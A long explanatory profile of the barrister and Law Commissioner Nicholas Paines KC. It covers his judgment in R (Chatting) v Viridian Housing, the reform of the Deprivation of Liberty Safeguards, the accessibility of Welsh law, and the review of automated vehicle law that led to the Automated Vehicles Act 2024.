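# Nicholas Paines KC: barrister, judge and Law Commissioner

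## Barrister and part-time judge, 1978 to 2013

Nicholas Paines KC is an English barrister who practised in European Union law and public law, which governs the powers and duties of public bodies. From 2013 to 2024 he was a Law Commissioner for England and Wales. The Law Commission is the independent statutory body that reviews the law and recommends reforms to government. Paines led its public law team, whose projects included the review of the law on automated vehicles. By the time he joined the Commission, he had been a barrister for 35 years and had sat part-time as a judge in several courts and tribunals.

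### Practice and judicial posts

Gray's Inn called Paines to the Bar, making him a barrister, in 1978. It is one of the four Inns of Court, the London professional societies that alone can call people to the Bar in England and Wales. He became Queen's Counsel (QC), the senior rank of barrister, in 1997. The title changed to King's Counsel (KC) in September 2022, so he is "QC" in earlier sources. The 1978 and 1997 dates come from *Nicholas Paines QC Appointed Deputy High Court Judge* (2010), an announcement by Monckton Chambers, the group of self-employed barristers in Gray's Inn with whom he shared premises and staff. Neither that announcement nor the government's notice *Appointment of a Law Commissioner* (2013) includes his university education.

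The government described his practice as focused on EU and public law. Monckton Chambers' *Nicholas Paines QC appointed Law Commissioner* (2013) called him "a leading silk" in both fields, though chambers would be expected to praise a departing member. He also belonged to the Bar of Northern Ireland, a separate legal jurisdiction.

None of these notices lists his cases, and the one appeal described here is only a small part of a long career. In Taylor and Wood v Regina he acted for the Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales. Taylor and Wood had taken part in a conspiracy to evade excise duty and faced confiscation orders, which require offenders to pay over what they have gained from crime. They argued that the regulations making them liable for the duty conflicted with an EU directive and with the Act of Parliament under which ministers had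 made them. If the regulations were invalid, the two men would not have owed the duty and so would not have gained by failing to pay it. They also argued that the orders were disproportionate and contrary to the Human Rights Act, because other conspirators had owed the same duty. Monckton Chambers' *Court of Appeal upholds excise duty rules in confiscation appeal* reports that the court rejected both arguments and dismissed the appeals.

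An advocate puts the client's case, so that result is not evidence of Paines's own opinions on excise duty or confiscation. Under the profession's "cab-rank rule", a self-employed barrister must also generally accept a case in his field, whoever the client is.

His work as a judge is better evidence of how he reasoned. English courts depend heavily on practising lawyers who sit as judges for part of the year, and Paines held four such posts. He was a Recorder, a part-time judge of the Crown Court, which tries the more serious criminal cases. He was also a deputy judge of the Upper Tribunal, in the chamber that hears appeals on matters such as welfare benefits. He held both posts by March 2010, when Monckton announced his appointment as a deputy High Court judge. By November 2013 he was also sitting in the tax chamber of the First-tier Tribunal, where taxpayers challenge decisions by the revenue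 authorities.

The High Court appointment allowed him to sit in the Administrative Court, the part of the High Court that deals with judicial review. In a judicial review, the claimant asks the court to rule that a public body acted unlawfully. The judge considers whether the body had the power to act as it did, followed a fair procedure, took the relevant matters into account and came to a rational conclusion, but not whether it made the best decision. One of the cases Paines heard in that court depended on this limit on the judge's role, and lawyers have continued to cite it.

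### R (Chatting) v Viridian Housing

Miss Chatting was an elderly woman with physical and mental impairments. Wandsworth council had arranged accommodation for her under section 21 of the National Assistance Act 1948, then the main statute on residential care for adults. Viridian Housing, a charity, owned the building and provided her care, but then decided to stop providing personal care altogether. According to Garden Court Chambers' *Housing Law Bulletin* (2012), Viridian remained her landlord and arranged for a specialist contractor to look after her. She and her niece feared the change would put her flat at risk, and the niece brought a judicial review as her "litigation friend", the person who conducts a case for someone unable to do so.

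Accounts of the facts differ somewhat. The barristers Auburn and Tankel, writing in *Local Government Lawyer*, treated the case as a dispute about closing a care home and moving the residents out. Paines described it as one care provider taking over from another, which fits the Garden Court version better.

Miss Chatting's lawyers made two complaints against Viridian. They argued that the transfer broke a compromise that had ended earlier litigation, under which two residents could stay for as long as they needed only social care and not nursing. They also relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to respect for private life. Paines dismissed both complaints. Auburn and Tankel note that he accepted that Article 8 bound a private home of this kind, because in 2008 Parliament had reversed a House of Lords ruling to the contrary. He also accepted that a home might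 in principle breach the right by the way it stopped providing care. But nobody had promised Miss Chatting a home for life, and her 17 years' residence did not oblige a private provider to carry on. The change in the carer's legal identity did no substantive harm to her private life, so Viridian had no duty to consult her about it.

The complaint against the council raised the more general point. Under section 1(5) of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, anyone who acts or decides under the Act on behalf of a person who lacks capacity must do so in that person's best interests. Section 4 sets out how to determine those interests, taking account of the person's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. In the UK Supreme Court's *N (Appellant) v ACCG and others (Respondents)* (2017), Lady Hale later described this as finding what would be best "for this particular individual". An independent social worker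 had reported that a "residential unit of one", in effect a care home with a single resident, was consistent with Miss Chatting's best interests. Her lawyers argued that the council therefore had to decide according to those interests.

The lawyers needed to link the 2005 Act to the council's functions under the 1948 Act, and they relied on government guidance to do so. The Local Authority Social Services Act 1970 required councils to act under ministerial guidance on social care. The 2010 guidance, *Prioritising Need*, referred to the principles of the Mental Capacity Act, including best interests. The lawyers also cited a case in which another judge had quashed a decision by Croydon council because it had not consulted adequately about a man who lacked capacity. Wandsworth replied that it had treated Miss Chatting's best interests as a relevant consideration, but that they were not decisive.

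Paines agreed with the council and found no legal duty, enforceable by judicial review, to arrange care for her in a one-person unit at a particular address. He then considered the Mental Capacity Act in paragraphs 99 and 100, which 39 Essex Chambers' *(Chatting) v (1) Viridian Housing (2) LB Wandsworth* (2012) reproduces in full. In paragraph 99 he held that the council would have broken the law if it had treated her best interests as irrelevant, because section 21(2) of the 1948 Act required it to have regard to her welfare. But her incapacity did not make best interests "the yardstick by which all care decisions are to be made".

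Paines gave his reason in paragraph 100, relying on section 1(5), which covers acts and decisions "for or on behalf of" the person. He read the Act's procedures as a substitute for the capacity that the person has lost, so they apply only where someone with capacity would have made the decision or taken part in it. The council had decided not to press for the flat to be registered as a one-person home, and had apparently agreed to a novation, by which Gold Care replaced Viridian as the contracted provider. These were the council's decisions and did not legally require Miss Chatting's assent, and "no decision, or participation in a decision was involved on her part". It was enough that the council could rationally conclude that they were compatible with her welfare, and the claim failed.

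A resident with full capacity who is offered places in two care homes can choose between them. If she loses capacity, somebody must choose for her, in her best interests. But even with full capacity she could not order the council to create a third home or to keep a contract with a particular company, so nobody acting for her can do so either.

### Reception and later cases

Practitioners liked the judgment. Commentators at 39 Essex Chambers called the two paragraphs "extremely clear" and suggested they were correct. They had often seen public bodies treat the delivery of care as a best-interests question, when the legal question is what the person needs and whether the care offered meets those needs. Auburn and Tankel also thought the reasoning right, though they belong to the same chambers, so their view is not fully independent. Garden Court Chambers' *2013 01 Incapacity* (2013) took a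 similar view and recommended paragraphs 91 to 100 as a useful explanation of how the Mental Capacity Act and public law fit together.

The 39 Essex commentators noticed a difficulty with people who refuse a suitable place. A person with capacity who refuses can release the council from its duty to provide one. If the person lacks capacity, someone has to consider whether refusal is in her best interests, and the council may need to go to the Court of Protection, the specialist court for people who cannot make their own decisions. A single episode of care can therefore involve both the council's decision about what to offer and the person's decision about whether to accept it.

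A deputy High Court judge's judgment does not bind other High Court judges, so it mattered that the Court of Appeal took up the passage in 2015. The case, Re MN, concerned a profoundly disabled young man in a care home. His parents wanted him to visit their house and his mother to help with his intimate care. The home would not agree, and the NHS body responsible for him would not pay for other carers. Sir James Munby, who gave the lead judgment, held that the Court of Protection could choose only between the available options and could not compel a public authority to provide another. 39 Essex Chambers' *In the Matter of MN (Adult)* (2015) records that he specifically endorsed Paines's sentence about the yardstick. The Legal Action Group's textbook for practitioners, *The approach of the Administrative Court*, quotes the same passage as its starting point and places the endorsement at paragraph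 24 of Munby's judgment.

Munby also gave a reason for the distinction beyond the wording of section 1(5). As ICLR's law reporters summarise him, the Court of Protection focuses narrowly on one person's welfare, while a public authority must consider many people competing for scarce resources. A best-interests ruling on something the authority had declined to fund would put improper pressure on it.

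The parents' lawyers replied in the Supreme Court that if the Court of Protection may consider only the available options, an authority can close down the inquiry by refusing to fund anything except its own plan. They wanted the court to find the facts and identify the man's best interests first. The authority would then have to face those findings, and the family could seek judicial review if it still refused. Lady Hale rejected the argument in 2017, and the other four justices agreed with her. She wrote that the person making a decision for someone without capacity "is in no better position" than that person, and that the court need not hold a hearing that would serve no useful purpose. Families can still challenge an authority by judicial review, but the judge then examines whether the decision was lawful and does not make it afresh, as Miss Chatting's niece had found.

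It is unclear how much of this is due to Paines. ICLR's *In re N (An Adult)* lists Chatting among the authorities for the Court of Appeal but not for the Supreme Court. Lady Hale took the principle from the Act and from decisions of the highest court, and she traced it to the Law Commission's 1995 report, from which the Act grew. The Commission wrote in that report that the court's role was to "stand in the shoes of the person concerned", with no power to demand services that the person could not have demanded. Paines therefore did not invent the distinction, but he applied it to a council's everyday dealings with a care provider, in language that other lawyers quoted.

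Its reach became uncertain again in 2026. Doctors at Epsom and St Helier hospitals had decided not to continue dialysis for a man who never regained consciousness after a severe stroke. They treated this as a clinical decision and did not refer the family's objection to the Court of Protection. The Court of Appeal held in the Townsend case that they should have. New Law Journal's *Court of Appeal rules on clinical decisions & mental capacity* (2026) quotes Lord Justice Baker as saying that "any decision about the care and treatment of a mentally incapacitated adult" must follow the patient's best interests. Taken literally, those words contradict paragraph 99 of Chatting.

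There are grounds for a narrower reading. Townsend was about life-sustaining treatment, and Baker accepted that the court cannot make doctors give treatment they consider clinically inappropriate. The Court of Appeal is also bound by the Supreme Court's 2017 decision. But *Is there space for clinical decision-making in relation to incapacitated adults?*, a commentary on the ruling from Mental Capacity Law and Policy, raises the concern that Baker's principle extends on its face even to decisions about funding cancer drugs and sits uncomfortably with what Lady Hale had said. The Supreme Court has since given the hospital trust permission to appeal, and the family has cross-appealed. As of 7 July 2026, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve's *Supreme Court to hear Townsend*, the court had not yet fixed a hearing date.

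## Law Commissioner for public law and Welsh law, 2013 to 2024

The Mental Capacity Act, which Paines had interpreted in *Chatting*, originated in a Law Commission report. He joined the Commission on 18 November 2013, for an initial term of five years, to lead its work on public law.

### How the Commission works

The Law Commissions Act 1965 created the Commission, and a separate one for Scotland, to help simplify and modernise the law. The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts and justice, appoints all five commissioners. The chair is a Court of Appeal judge, and the other four are usually senior academics or practitioners.

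Most projects come from a programme of work that the Lord Chancellor has approved, or from a minister's request. The team studies how the existing law works and then publishes a consultation paper with provisional proposals, to which anyone may reply. The replies can change the proposals a good deal. The project usually ends with a final report, often with a draft Bill that ministers can put before Parliament.

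Only a legislature can turn a Law Commission report into law, and ministers decide whether to bring in a Bill. They may adopt all of the report, parts of it or none of it. Judges may use a report to understand an Act that came out of it, as Lady Hale did in 2017, but they do not have to follow the report.

The Law Commission Act 2009 put some pressure on ministers by requiring the Lord Chancellor to tell Parliament every year which of the Commission's recommendations the government has and has not implemented. The requirement has not worked well. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations* covers five years at once, from January 2018 to January 2023. At a House of Commons committee hearing, the MP Edward Timpson raised the missing reports with Sir Nicholas Green, who had become the Commission's chair in 2018. Green told the committee that Dominic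 Raab, as a junior minister, had introduced cuts to the Commission in 2017 and 2018. The Commission makes its recommendations independently but relies on the government for money and legislation.

Each commissioner other than the chair leads one area of law, with a team manager, lawyers and research assistants. The job includes negotiating with ministers, working with the drafters of Bills and speaking to the press. According to the Law Commission's description of the role, all the commissioners discuss and agree the key policy issues in every project, and every report is their collective work. A report from Paines's team therefore shows what he was willing to accept, but not which parts he wrote or argued for. He also shares responsibility for reports that other teams prepared on criminal law or property law.

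### Two terms in office

Paines succeeded Frances Patterson, who had been commissioner since 2010 and left to become a High Court judge. The post was full-time, so he gave up his practice, though he continued to sit as a deputy High Court judge. In 2018 the government reappointed him for another five years. He declared no political activity for either appointment.

By then his title was Commissioner for Public Law and the Law in Wales. In the Law Commission's notice of the reappointment, Sir David Bean, then its chair, called him the first commissioner with specific responsibility for Welsh law. The notice highlighted two projects from his first term, the review of the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards and the work on making Welsh law more accessible. According to the notice, the governments concerned had accepted both, and both were on their way to implementation. The Welsh project was implemented,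 but the replacement for the Safeguards has still not come into force.

### The Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards

Conditions such as dementia or a severe learning disability can leave people unable to decide where to live or what care to accept. Their carers may have to watch them all day and stop them from leaving. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows the state to deprive someone of liberty only under a proper legal procedure, with a right to take the matter to court. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights found that the United Kingdom had no such procedure for an autistic man whom a hospital had kept informally. Parliament responded in 2007 by adding the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards to the Mental Capacity Act.

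The Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards apply to adults in hospitals and care homes. The hospital or home applies to a supervisory body, which in England is the local council. Two independent assessors then examine the case, including whether the confinement is in the person's best interests. If the council authorises the confinement, the person gets a representative and can challenge the decision in the Court of Protection. The authorisation doesn't cover medical treatment. For people living elsewhere, such as in supported housing, the carers must ask a court for permission.

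A House of Lords committee concluded in March 2014 that the Safeguards were not fit for purpose. Days later, in the Cheshire West case, the Supreme Court held that a person who lacked capacity was deprived of liberty, even if they were content, when they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. The ruling made the difficulty much worse, because this "acid test" covered many care-home residents whom nobody had previously thought of as detained. Applications rose about tenfold in a year.

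Councils never caught up with the applications. They received an estimated 270,650 in 2021–22 and completed only 20% of the standard ones within the legal limit of 21 days, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Applications for Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards in England continue to rise*. Two years later the number of applications had reached 332,455. Local Government Lawyer's *Consultation on Liberty Protection Safeguards to be launched by Government next year* reports that the government put the backlog at 123,790 people when it announced a new consultation in October 2025. People in the backlog could be confined without legal authority, which the Safeguards were meant to prevent.

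The Department of Health asked the Commission to review the scheme in 2014. In a 2015 consultation paper, the team first proposed a plan that would have given extra protection even to people whose care did not amount to a deprivation of liberty. After objections about the cost, the Commission dropped the extra protection in 2016 and concentrated on the people whom Article 5 covers. Its final report, *Mental Capacity and Deprivation of Liberty*, published in March 2017 with a draft Bill, recommended replacing the Safeguards with a new scheme, the Liberty Protection Safeguards.

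Under the new scheme, the body arranging the care, such as a hospital, another NHS body or a council, would authorise the confinement, ideally before it began. It would need evidence that the person lacked capacity and had a mental disorder, and that the arrangements were necessary and proportionate. Someone outside the person's day-to-day care would check the paperwork. If the person objected, an Approved Mental Capacity Professional would have to approve the arrangements. The scheme would apply from age 16 instead of 18 and in any setting, including the person's own home. An authorisation could last for one year, be renewed for another year, and then be renewed for three years.

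This would save effort by reserving the closest scrutiny for people who object and giving everyone else a lighter check. But some very vulnerable people do not object to anything, and their protection would depend on a body with its own interest in the placement. The Commission answered that a full assessment does not protect people who never receive one.

The report also recommended changes to best-interests decisions generally. Decision-makers would have had to give particular weight to the person's wishes and feelings, and to make a written record before relying on the Act's protection from liability for certain serious decisions.

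Parliament passed the Mental Capacity (Amendment) Act in May 2019. The Act adopted the main structure of the new scheme but left out those wider changes. The government also gave care-home managers a role in arranging assessments, which the Commission had not proposed. Peers objected that managers had a financial interest in keeping their residents, and the government narrowed the role before the Bill became law.

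Ministers planned to start the scheme in 2020 but postponed it several times. Browne Jacobson's *Liberty Protection Safeguards 2026 consultation announced* reports that the Conservative government put it off "beyond the life of this Parliament" in April 2023, and that its Labour successor promised in October 2025 to hold a consultation in the first half of 2026. The consultation had still not opened in June 2026, when BIHR's *The Supreme Court redefines how the right to liberty applies* (2026) said it was expected that year. The old Safeguards therefore remain in use, more than nine years after the Commission recommended replacing them.

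On 2 June 2026 seven Supreme Court justices unanimously overruled Cheshire West in a case brought by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), assessors must now weigh many factors, including the type and duration of the restrictions and whether the person objects. Someone who lacks capacity under the 2005 Act can also give valid consent to confinement if they have a basic understanding of their situation and can show that they accept it. The department expects far fewer authorisations in the long term.

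Opinion on the ruling is sharply divided. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' letter to the health secretary, *Supreme Court judgment on the meaning of “deprivation of liberty”* (2026), quotes the charities Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society as saying that the ruling "sets us back decades". Directors of council care services hoped it would let them concentrate on the people most in need. The committee pointed out that Article 5 is a minimum, so Parliament could protect more people than the Convention requires. Baroness Merron, a health minister, replied to similar concerns in the Lords that the Safeguards are "only one of several protections in place".

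The 2017 draft Bill and the 2019 Act both relied on the Article 5 meaning of deprivation of liberty instead of writing their own definition, so after the ruling the Commission's scheme would also cover fewer people than its designers expected. If applications fall sharply, the backlog becomes a much weaker argument for the scheme. But the ruling does not extend the Safeguards to 16-year-olds or to people in supported housing, and for them the case for a procedure outside the courts is as strong as it was in 2017.

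### The form and accessibility of Welsh law

England and Wales share a legal system, but since devolution they have had different laws on many subjects. Powers moved to Cardiff in stages from 1999. After a referendum in 2011, the Welsh Assembly (now the Senedd) could pass its own Acts on devolved subjects such as health, education and planning.

It became very hard to find out what the law in Wales was. A 1999 order had transferred many of the Secretary of State's powers under older Acts of Parliament to the Assembly, and a 2006 Act then passed them to the Welsh ministers, but the text of the older Acts often still named the Secretary of State. Parliament and the Assembly had also amended the same Acts in different ways, so a reader had to work out which version of a section applied in Wales. The Assembly made laws in Welsh and English, with equal status, but Acts of Parliament were in English,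 so a Welsh speaker could read only some of the law in Welsh.

The Commission consulted in 2015 and published *Form and Accessibility of the Law Applicable in Wales* in June 2016. Its main recommendation was a long programme of consolidation and codification. Consolidation gathers scattered provisions into one Act, largely without changing their effect. But the law scatters again as soon as legislators pass new freestanding Acts on the same subject. The Commission therefore wanted the consolidated law to become a set of codes, one for each subject, with later changes made by amending them.

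Governments tend to put off consolidating and codifying the law because it takes up drafters' and legislators' time without producing new policy. The Legislation (Wales) Act 2019 addresses this by requiring the Counsel General, the Welsh Government's chief legal adviser, to keep the accessibility of Welsh law under review. The Counsel General and the Welsh ministers must prepare a programme for improving it in each Senedd term, including work on consolidation and codification. The Act also gave new Welsh legislation its own rules of interpretation.

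The first consolidation under the programme was the Historic Environment (Wales) Act 2023, which brought together the law on listed buildings, ancient monuments and conservation areas. Much of that law had been in Acts of 1979 and 1990 that Wales shared with England. Consolidating one subject in seven years is slow progress, and a duty to have a programme does not oblige the Senedd to pass any particular code. The project still did better than the work on the Safeguards, where Parliament passed the Act but ministers never brought the new scheme into force.

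### Other projects and the end of his term

Paines's team also worked on simplifying the Immigration Rules, which set out who may enter and stay in the United Kingdom, and on bringing the laws on different elections into one consistent framework. Both projects produced final reports in 2020. For Wales, the team reviewed planning law, the tribunals that deal with devolved subjects, and the safety of disused coal tips. The coal tips report of 2022 led to a Senedd Act in 2025. The team's joint review of automated vehicles with the Scottish Law Commission also led to legislation.

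His second term was due to end in November 2023. The Commission advertised for a successor that spring, with applications closing on 31 May, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Law Commission to recruit new Commissioner for Public Law* (2023). His successor, Alison Young, a professor of public law at Cambridge, did not start until 18 March 2024. The Law Commission's list of former commissioners dates Paines's service from 2013 to 2024, so he evidently stayed on after November. His term was most likely extended briefly to cover the delay, though neither the list nor the Commission's notice of Young's appointment mentions an extension.

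Young took over projects on disabled children's social care and autonomous aviation, and was still in the post in June 2026, according to the Law Commission's annual report (2026). The notice of her appointment lists no new post for Paines, and it is unclear what professional work he has done since leaving.

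## The review of automated vehicle law and the Act that followed

In 2018 the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a unit of the UK government's transport and business departments, asked the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission to review the law on automated vehicles. These vehicles can drive themselves for at least part of a journey without a person controlling or monitoring them. Road traffic law puts most duties on a human driver, and the centre wanted to know who should carry those duties when a vehicle drives itself. The review did not cover whether automation was desirable.

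The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission published their conclusions in January 2022 in *Automated Vehicles*, known as the joint report. The UK Parliament controls most road traffic law, but some of it is devolved, including the Scottish offence of disobeying a road sign. The Commissions worked towards one scheme for the whole of Great Britain because they thought the public would not be able to follow rules on who was responsible if those rules changed at the border.

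The Law Commission assigned the review to Paines's team. The lead lawyers were Jessica Uguccioni, Tamara Goriely and Connor Champ, and the joint report also thanks Henni Ouahes, the head of public law. The Scottish Law Commission's *Automated vehicles* lists David Bartos as the Scottish commissioner for the project, but the joint report is the collective work of both Commissions.

### Three consultations

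The first consultation paper, in November 2018, covered safety checks, criminal and civil liability, and whether road rules needed adapting for artificial intelligence. It received 178 written responses. The second, in October 2019, covered passenger services with no responsible person on board and proposed a national licence for the companies running them. It received 109 written responses, and many respondents found its distinctions between passenger services, freight and private vehicles too complicated.

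The third paper, in December 2020, therefore proposed one licensing scheme for every vehicle travelling without a responsible person inside. It also set out the whole framework, in which a regulator, instead of the criminal courts, would deal with a self-driving vehicle's traffic offences and try to prevent them from happening again. This paper drew 117 responses, bringing the total to 404. The Commissions also held more than 350 meetings.

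Some proposals changed again before the joint report. The Commissions had considered letting a developer submit a driving system for approval separately from the vehicle. Safety specialists objected that a small change in a sensor's position can affect how the system detects the road, so the Commissions decided to assess the whole vehicle. They had also been willing to call a vehicle self-driving even if a worker in a control room was monitoring it for hazards. A significant minority of respondents asked why monitoring from a distance should count differently from monitoring in the driving seat. The Commissions were persuaded and adopted one test for both.

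### How the scheme works

Engineers commonly grade driving automation on a six-level scale, according to what the designer intends a feature to do. The Commissions instead wanted a test that a regulator could apply, and they did not tie it to any level.

A vehicle would first need technical approval, which allows the manufacturer to sell it. It would then go through a new stage, authorisation, which determines whether any of its features count as self-driving. The regulator would have to be satisfied that the feature could drive safely and legally even if nobody was monitoring the road, the vehicle or the way it drove. The regulator would also specify where the feature could operate, such as on motorways only, and whether someone had to sit ready at the controls. The law needs a sharp line between self-driving and driver assistance, even though a very good driver-assistance system may behave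 much like a self-driving one, because it would be unfair to let people look away and then blame them for what they miss.

The company that puts the vehicle forward becomes its authorised self-driving entity. It can be a manufacturer, a software developer or a partnership between them. It submits a safety case, with evidence of how the vehicle will handle the situations it is likely to meet, and must show that it can afford to keep the vehicle safe and organise a recall. After authorisation, it is responsible to the regulator for how the vehicle drives itself.

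While a self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is a user-in-charge, not a driver. They must be qualified and fit to drive, so a drunk owner could not have the car drive them home from the pub. They have immunity from offences arising from the driving itself, such as speeding or careless driving, but not if they tamper with the system to make it run when it should not. They keep a driver's other duties, such as insuring the car, securing its load and making sure children wear seat belts.

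A feature designed for motorways has to hand over control when the car leaves the motorway. The car then issues a transition demand, using visual, audible and vibrating signals, and the user-in-charge has a set period to take over. The Commissions did not fix the length of this period. International rules for automated lane-keeping systems require at least ten seconds, but researchers have not agreed on how long people need to regain awareness of the road.

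The user-in-charge would not have to take over for any other reason. At its third level of automation, the engineers' standard expects the person in the seat to respond to a burst tyre, and German law expects drivers to notice "obvious circumstances" in which the system can no longer cope. The Commissions rejected both approaches because they feared that lists of such events would reflect what the vehicle could not do rather than what a person reading a book could reasonably notice.

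Other vehicles would carry only passengers, or nobody. A licensed company, the no-user-in-charge operator, would oversee each journey. Its staff would usually work in a remote operations centre and help when a vehicle met an obstruction or had a collision. They would not steer or brake, because that would be remote driving.

### Who is punished and who pays

The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 already dealt with compensation, and the Commissions judged it "good enough for now". When an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim directly, and the victim does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

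Suppose a car is driving itself while the user-in-charge reads a book. It runs a red light, hits a cyclist and breaks her leg. Under the Commissions' scheme, the police would contact the car's registered keeper, who would reply that the car was driving itself. The car's data should show whether that was true. The user-in-charge would not be guilty of running the light, but would still have to exchange details and report the accident.

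The police would pass the case to the regulator, which would ask the authorised self-driving entity what had gone wrong. The regulator could issue a warning, order the company to correct the fault, impose a civil penalty or suspend the authorisation. Nobody would prosecute the company for the red light. It would commit a crime only if it had misled the regulator or concealed safety information, and a more serious one if this led to a death or serious injury. The car's insurer would compensate the cyclist, though a court could reduce the amount if her carelessness had contributed to the accident.

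A user-in-charge who ignores a transition demand keeps the immunity until the transition period ends, so the result is the same if the car runs the light before then. If it runs the light afterwards, the user has a driver's legal responsibilities, even without having touched the wheel. Prosecutors could charge them with running the light, and perhaps with careless driving. Ignoring the demand is not an offence in itself, so there would be nothing to prosecute if the car parked safely and legally instead.

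The company could also face consequences. The Commissions expected a car to make at least a controlled stop in its lane, with its hazard lights flashing, if nobody took over, but this car drove through a junction. The regulator could investigate why, because its responsibilities include problems that arise around a handover.

The cyclist's claim is less straightforward this time. The 2018 Act applies when no individual is controlling the vehicle or needs to monitor it. Nobody was controlling this car, but somebody should have been once the period had ended. If a court decided that the car was still driving itself, the insurer would pay without proof of fault. Otherwise the cyclist would have to prove that the user was negligent, which should not be difficult, and the user's compulsory motor insurance would pay. The same insurer would probably pay either way.

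Both versions depend on good records. The international lane-keeping rules require a car to log when the system goes on or off and when it issues a transition demand, but not where the car is. The Commissions recommended recording the location as well. They also noted that collision detectors may miss an impact with a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. An expert group on AI and driving told them that if a car hit a pedestrian and nobody saw it, there would be no clear way to find out what had happened. The joint report does not solve this problem and calls for more work on data collection standards.

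### Objections to the scheme

Some respondents doubted that people could react to a transition demand as the scheme requires. People who are not driving lose concentration, and over time may lose skill. A few questioned whether anyone could safely take over a moving car without much more than ten seconds' warning. If they are right, the scheme could punish people for failing at something that most people do badly. The Commissions accepted that the evidence was uncertain, but replied that each company would have to show the regulator that its transition period was long enough, and the regulator would check. That is a reasonable answer if the regulator has good research to rely on, but there was little in 2022.

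A substantial minority wanted a stricter rule, under which a vehicle would count as self-driving only if it could leave the traffic and stop safely when nobody took over. The Commissions thought this unrealistic. Some British motorways have no hard shoulder, so the rule would hold the vehicle to a higher standard than a human driver, and it could delay the benefits of the technology. Their approach allows early vehicles to stop in a live lane, and the user-in-charge could then be prosecuted for stopping unnecessarily on a motorway.

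The Commissions conceded more on offences committed just after a handover. If a car turned the wrong way into a one-way street and then handed over control, the person taking over would already be committing an offence. The Commissions had proposed a defence that applied only if a competent and careful driver could not have avoided the offence. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, objected that this standard was too high. In the joint report the defence depends instead on what one could reasonably expect of such a driver in the circumstances.

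The insurer AXA asked for an explicit exemption for people who miss a transition demand because of a medical emergency. The Commissions recommended a new defence for Scotland, but in England and Wales they preferred to wait for a reform covering all driving offences. Under the existing law there, a driver with diabetes who collapses after missing an insulin dose may have to plead insanity. The Commissions called that law "clearly unsatisfactory", so leaving it in place was a weak point in their scheme.

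The joint report also discusses at some length an objection on behalf of victims. When bad driving kills someone, society usually blames and punishes the driver. Courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people for causing death or serious injury by driving between 2009 and 2018. If a self-driving car caused the same kind of collision as a drunk driver, nobody would go to prison, provided the company had been honest with the regulator. The Commissions answered that prosecution made no sense when no individual was driving, and that a regulator could require improvements to prevent another collision. This answer is persuasive about prevention, but it may not satisfy a bereaved family, and it makes the safety standard for these vehicles much more important.

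Respondents disagreed about that standard. Of the 89 who answered the question, 24 wanted vehicles to be safer than the average human driver, who is sometimes tired, distracted or drunk. Another 22 wanted them to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, which is much more demanding. Five preferred a comparison with drivers who do not cause at-fault accidents, and the other 38 suggested variations or something else. Developers argued that a very high standard would cause deaths by keeping safer vehicles off the road. Road safety groups and some insurers thought that the public would expect more than a small improvement. Groups representing vulnerable road users added that a lower injury total could hide a greater risk to cyclists or motorcyclists. The Commissions concluded that the choice was political, and recommended that the Secretary of State for Transport publish a measurable standard.

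### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The government introduced a Bill in November 2023, and it became law on 20 May 2024 as the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act adopts the main structure of the joint report, including authorisation, the authorised self-driving entity, the user-in-charge's immunity and licences for no-user-in-charge operators. It also makes it an offence to withhold safety information or give false safety information, restricts misleading marketing, and provides for permits for automated passenger services.

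On safety, the Act goes further than the joint report. The Secretary of State must prepare a statement of safety principles, but Parliament required those principles to aim for authorised vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that improve road safety in Great Britain. Parliament chose the most demanding of the three standards in the consultation. This standard is hard to test because careful drivers have very few accidents. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission had warned that even a comparison with ordinary drivers could take billions of miles of test driving. The decision to allow a vehicle on the road will therefore depend largely on judgement about how it handles particular situations.

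Two provisions on criminal liability matter for the red-light example. Section 50 lets ministers amend older laws on the driving or use of vehicles, which gives them the flexibility the Commissions wanted. Under section 51, a person who relies on the immunity in a criminal case has to prove certain facts, so the car's records could be as important to the user-in-charge as to the cyclist.

### Implementation and the London pilot

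Only Part 7 of the Act, on general matters, came into force immediately. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024* reports that those two sections are now fully in force, along with powers to make regulations on marketing and on some aspects of passenger permits. Most of the permit scheme began on 15 May 2026, without its civil sanctions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. The marketing restrictions will apply from 7 January 2027, according to *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

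None of these steps brought in the user-in-charge's immunity or the power to authorise vehicles. The government consulted on the detailed rules between December 2025 and March 2026 and aims to implement the Act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*. The previous government had planned to have the Act working in 2026.

Passengers in London can already ride in cars with automated driving systems, with a driver still on board. Uber and the British company Wayve launched the service in September 2026, and *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (Associated Press, 2026) called it the city's first self-driving taxi service. *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the supervised trial will last a year and that Transport for London has allowed no more than 15 cars to take part. Passengers who book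 an ordinary Uber may get one of the cars at no extra cost, and can switch to a conventional ride before it arrives.

The service does not use the new permits. In *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, Popa (2026) explains that the cars have private hire licences, which legally require a human driver. A driverless taxi service would need both a permit and the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), published in October, covers the criteria for consent, including road danger, congestion and accessibility, as well as job losses in the taxi trade.

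If a car in the trial ran a red light and injured a cyclist, the older law would almost certainly apply. The driver is there to watch the road and intervene, so the car would not be "driving itself" within the meaning of the 2018 Act. The police could prosecute the driver, and the cyclist would have to prove that someone was at fault before an insurer had to pay.

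## His public statements on automated and remote driving

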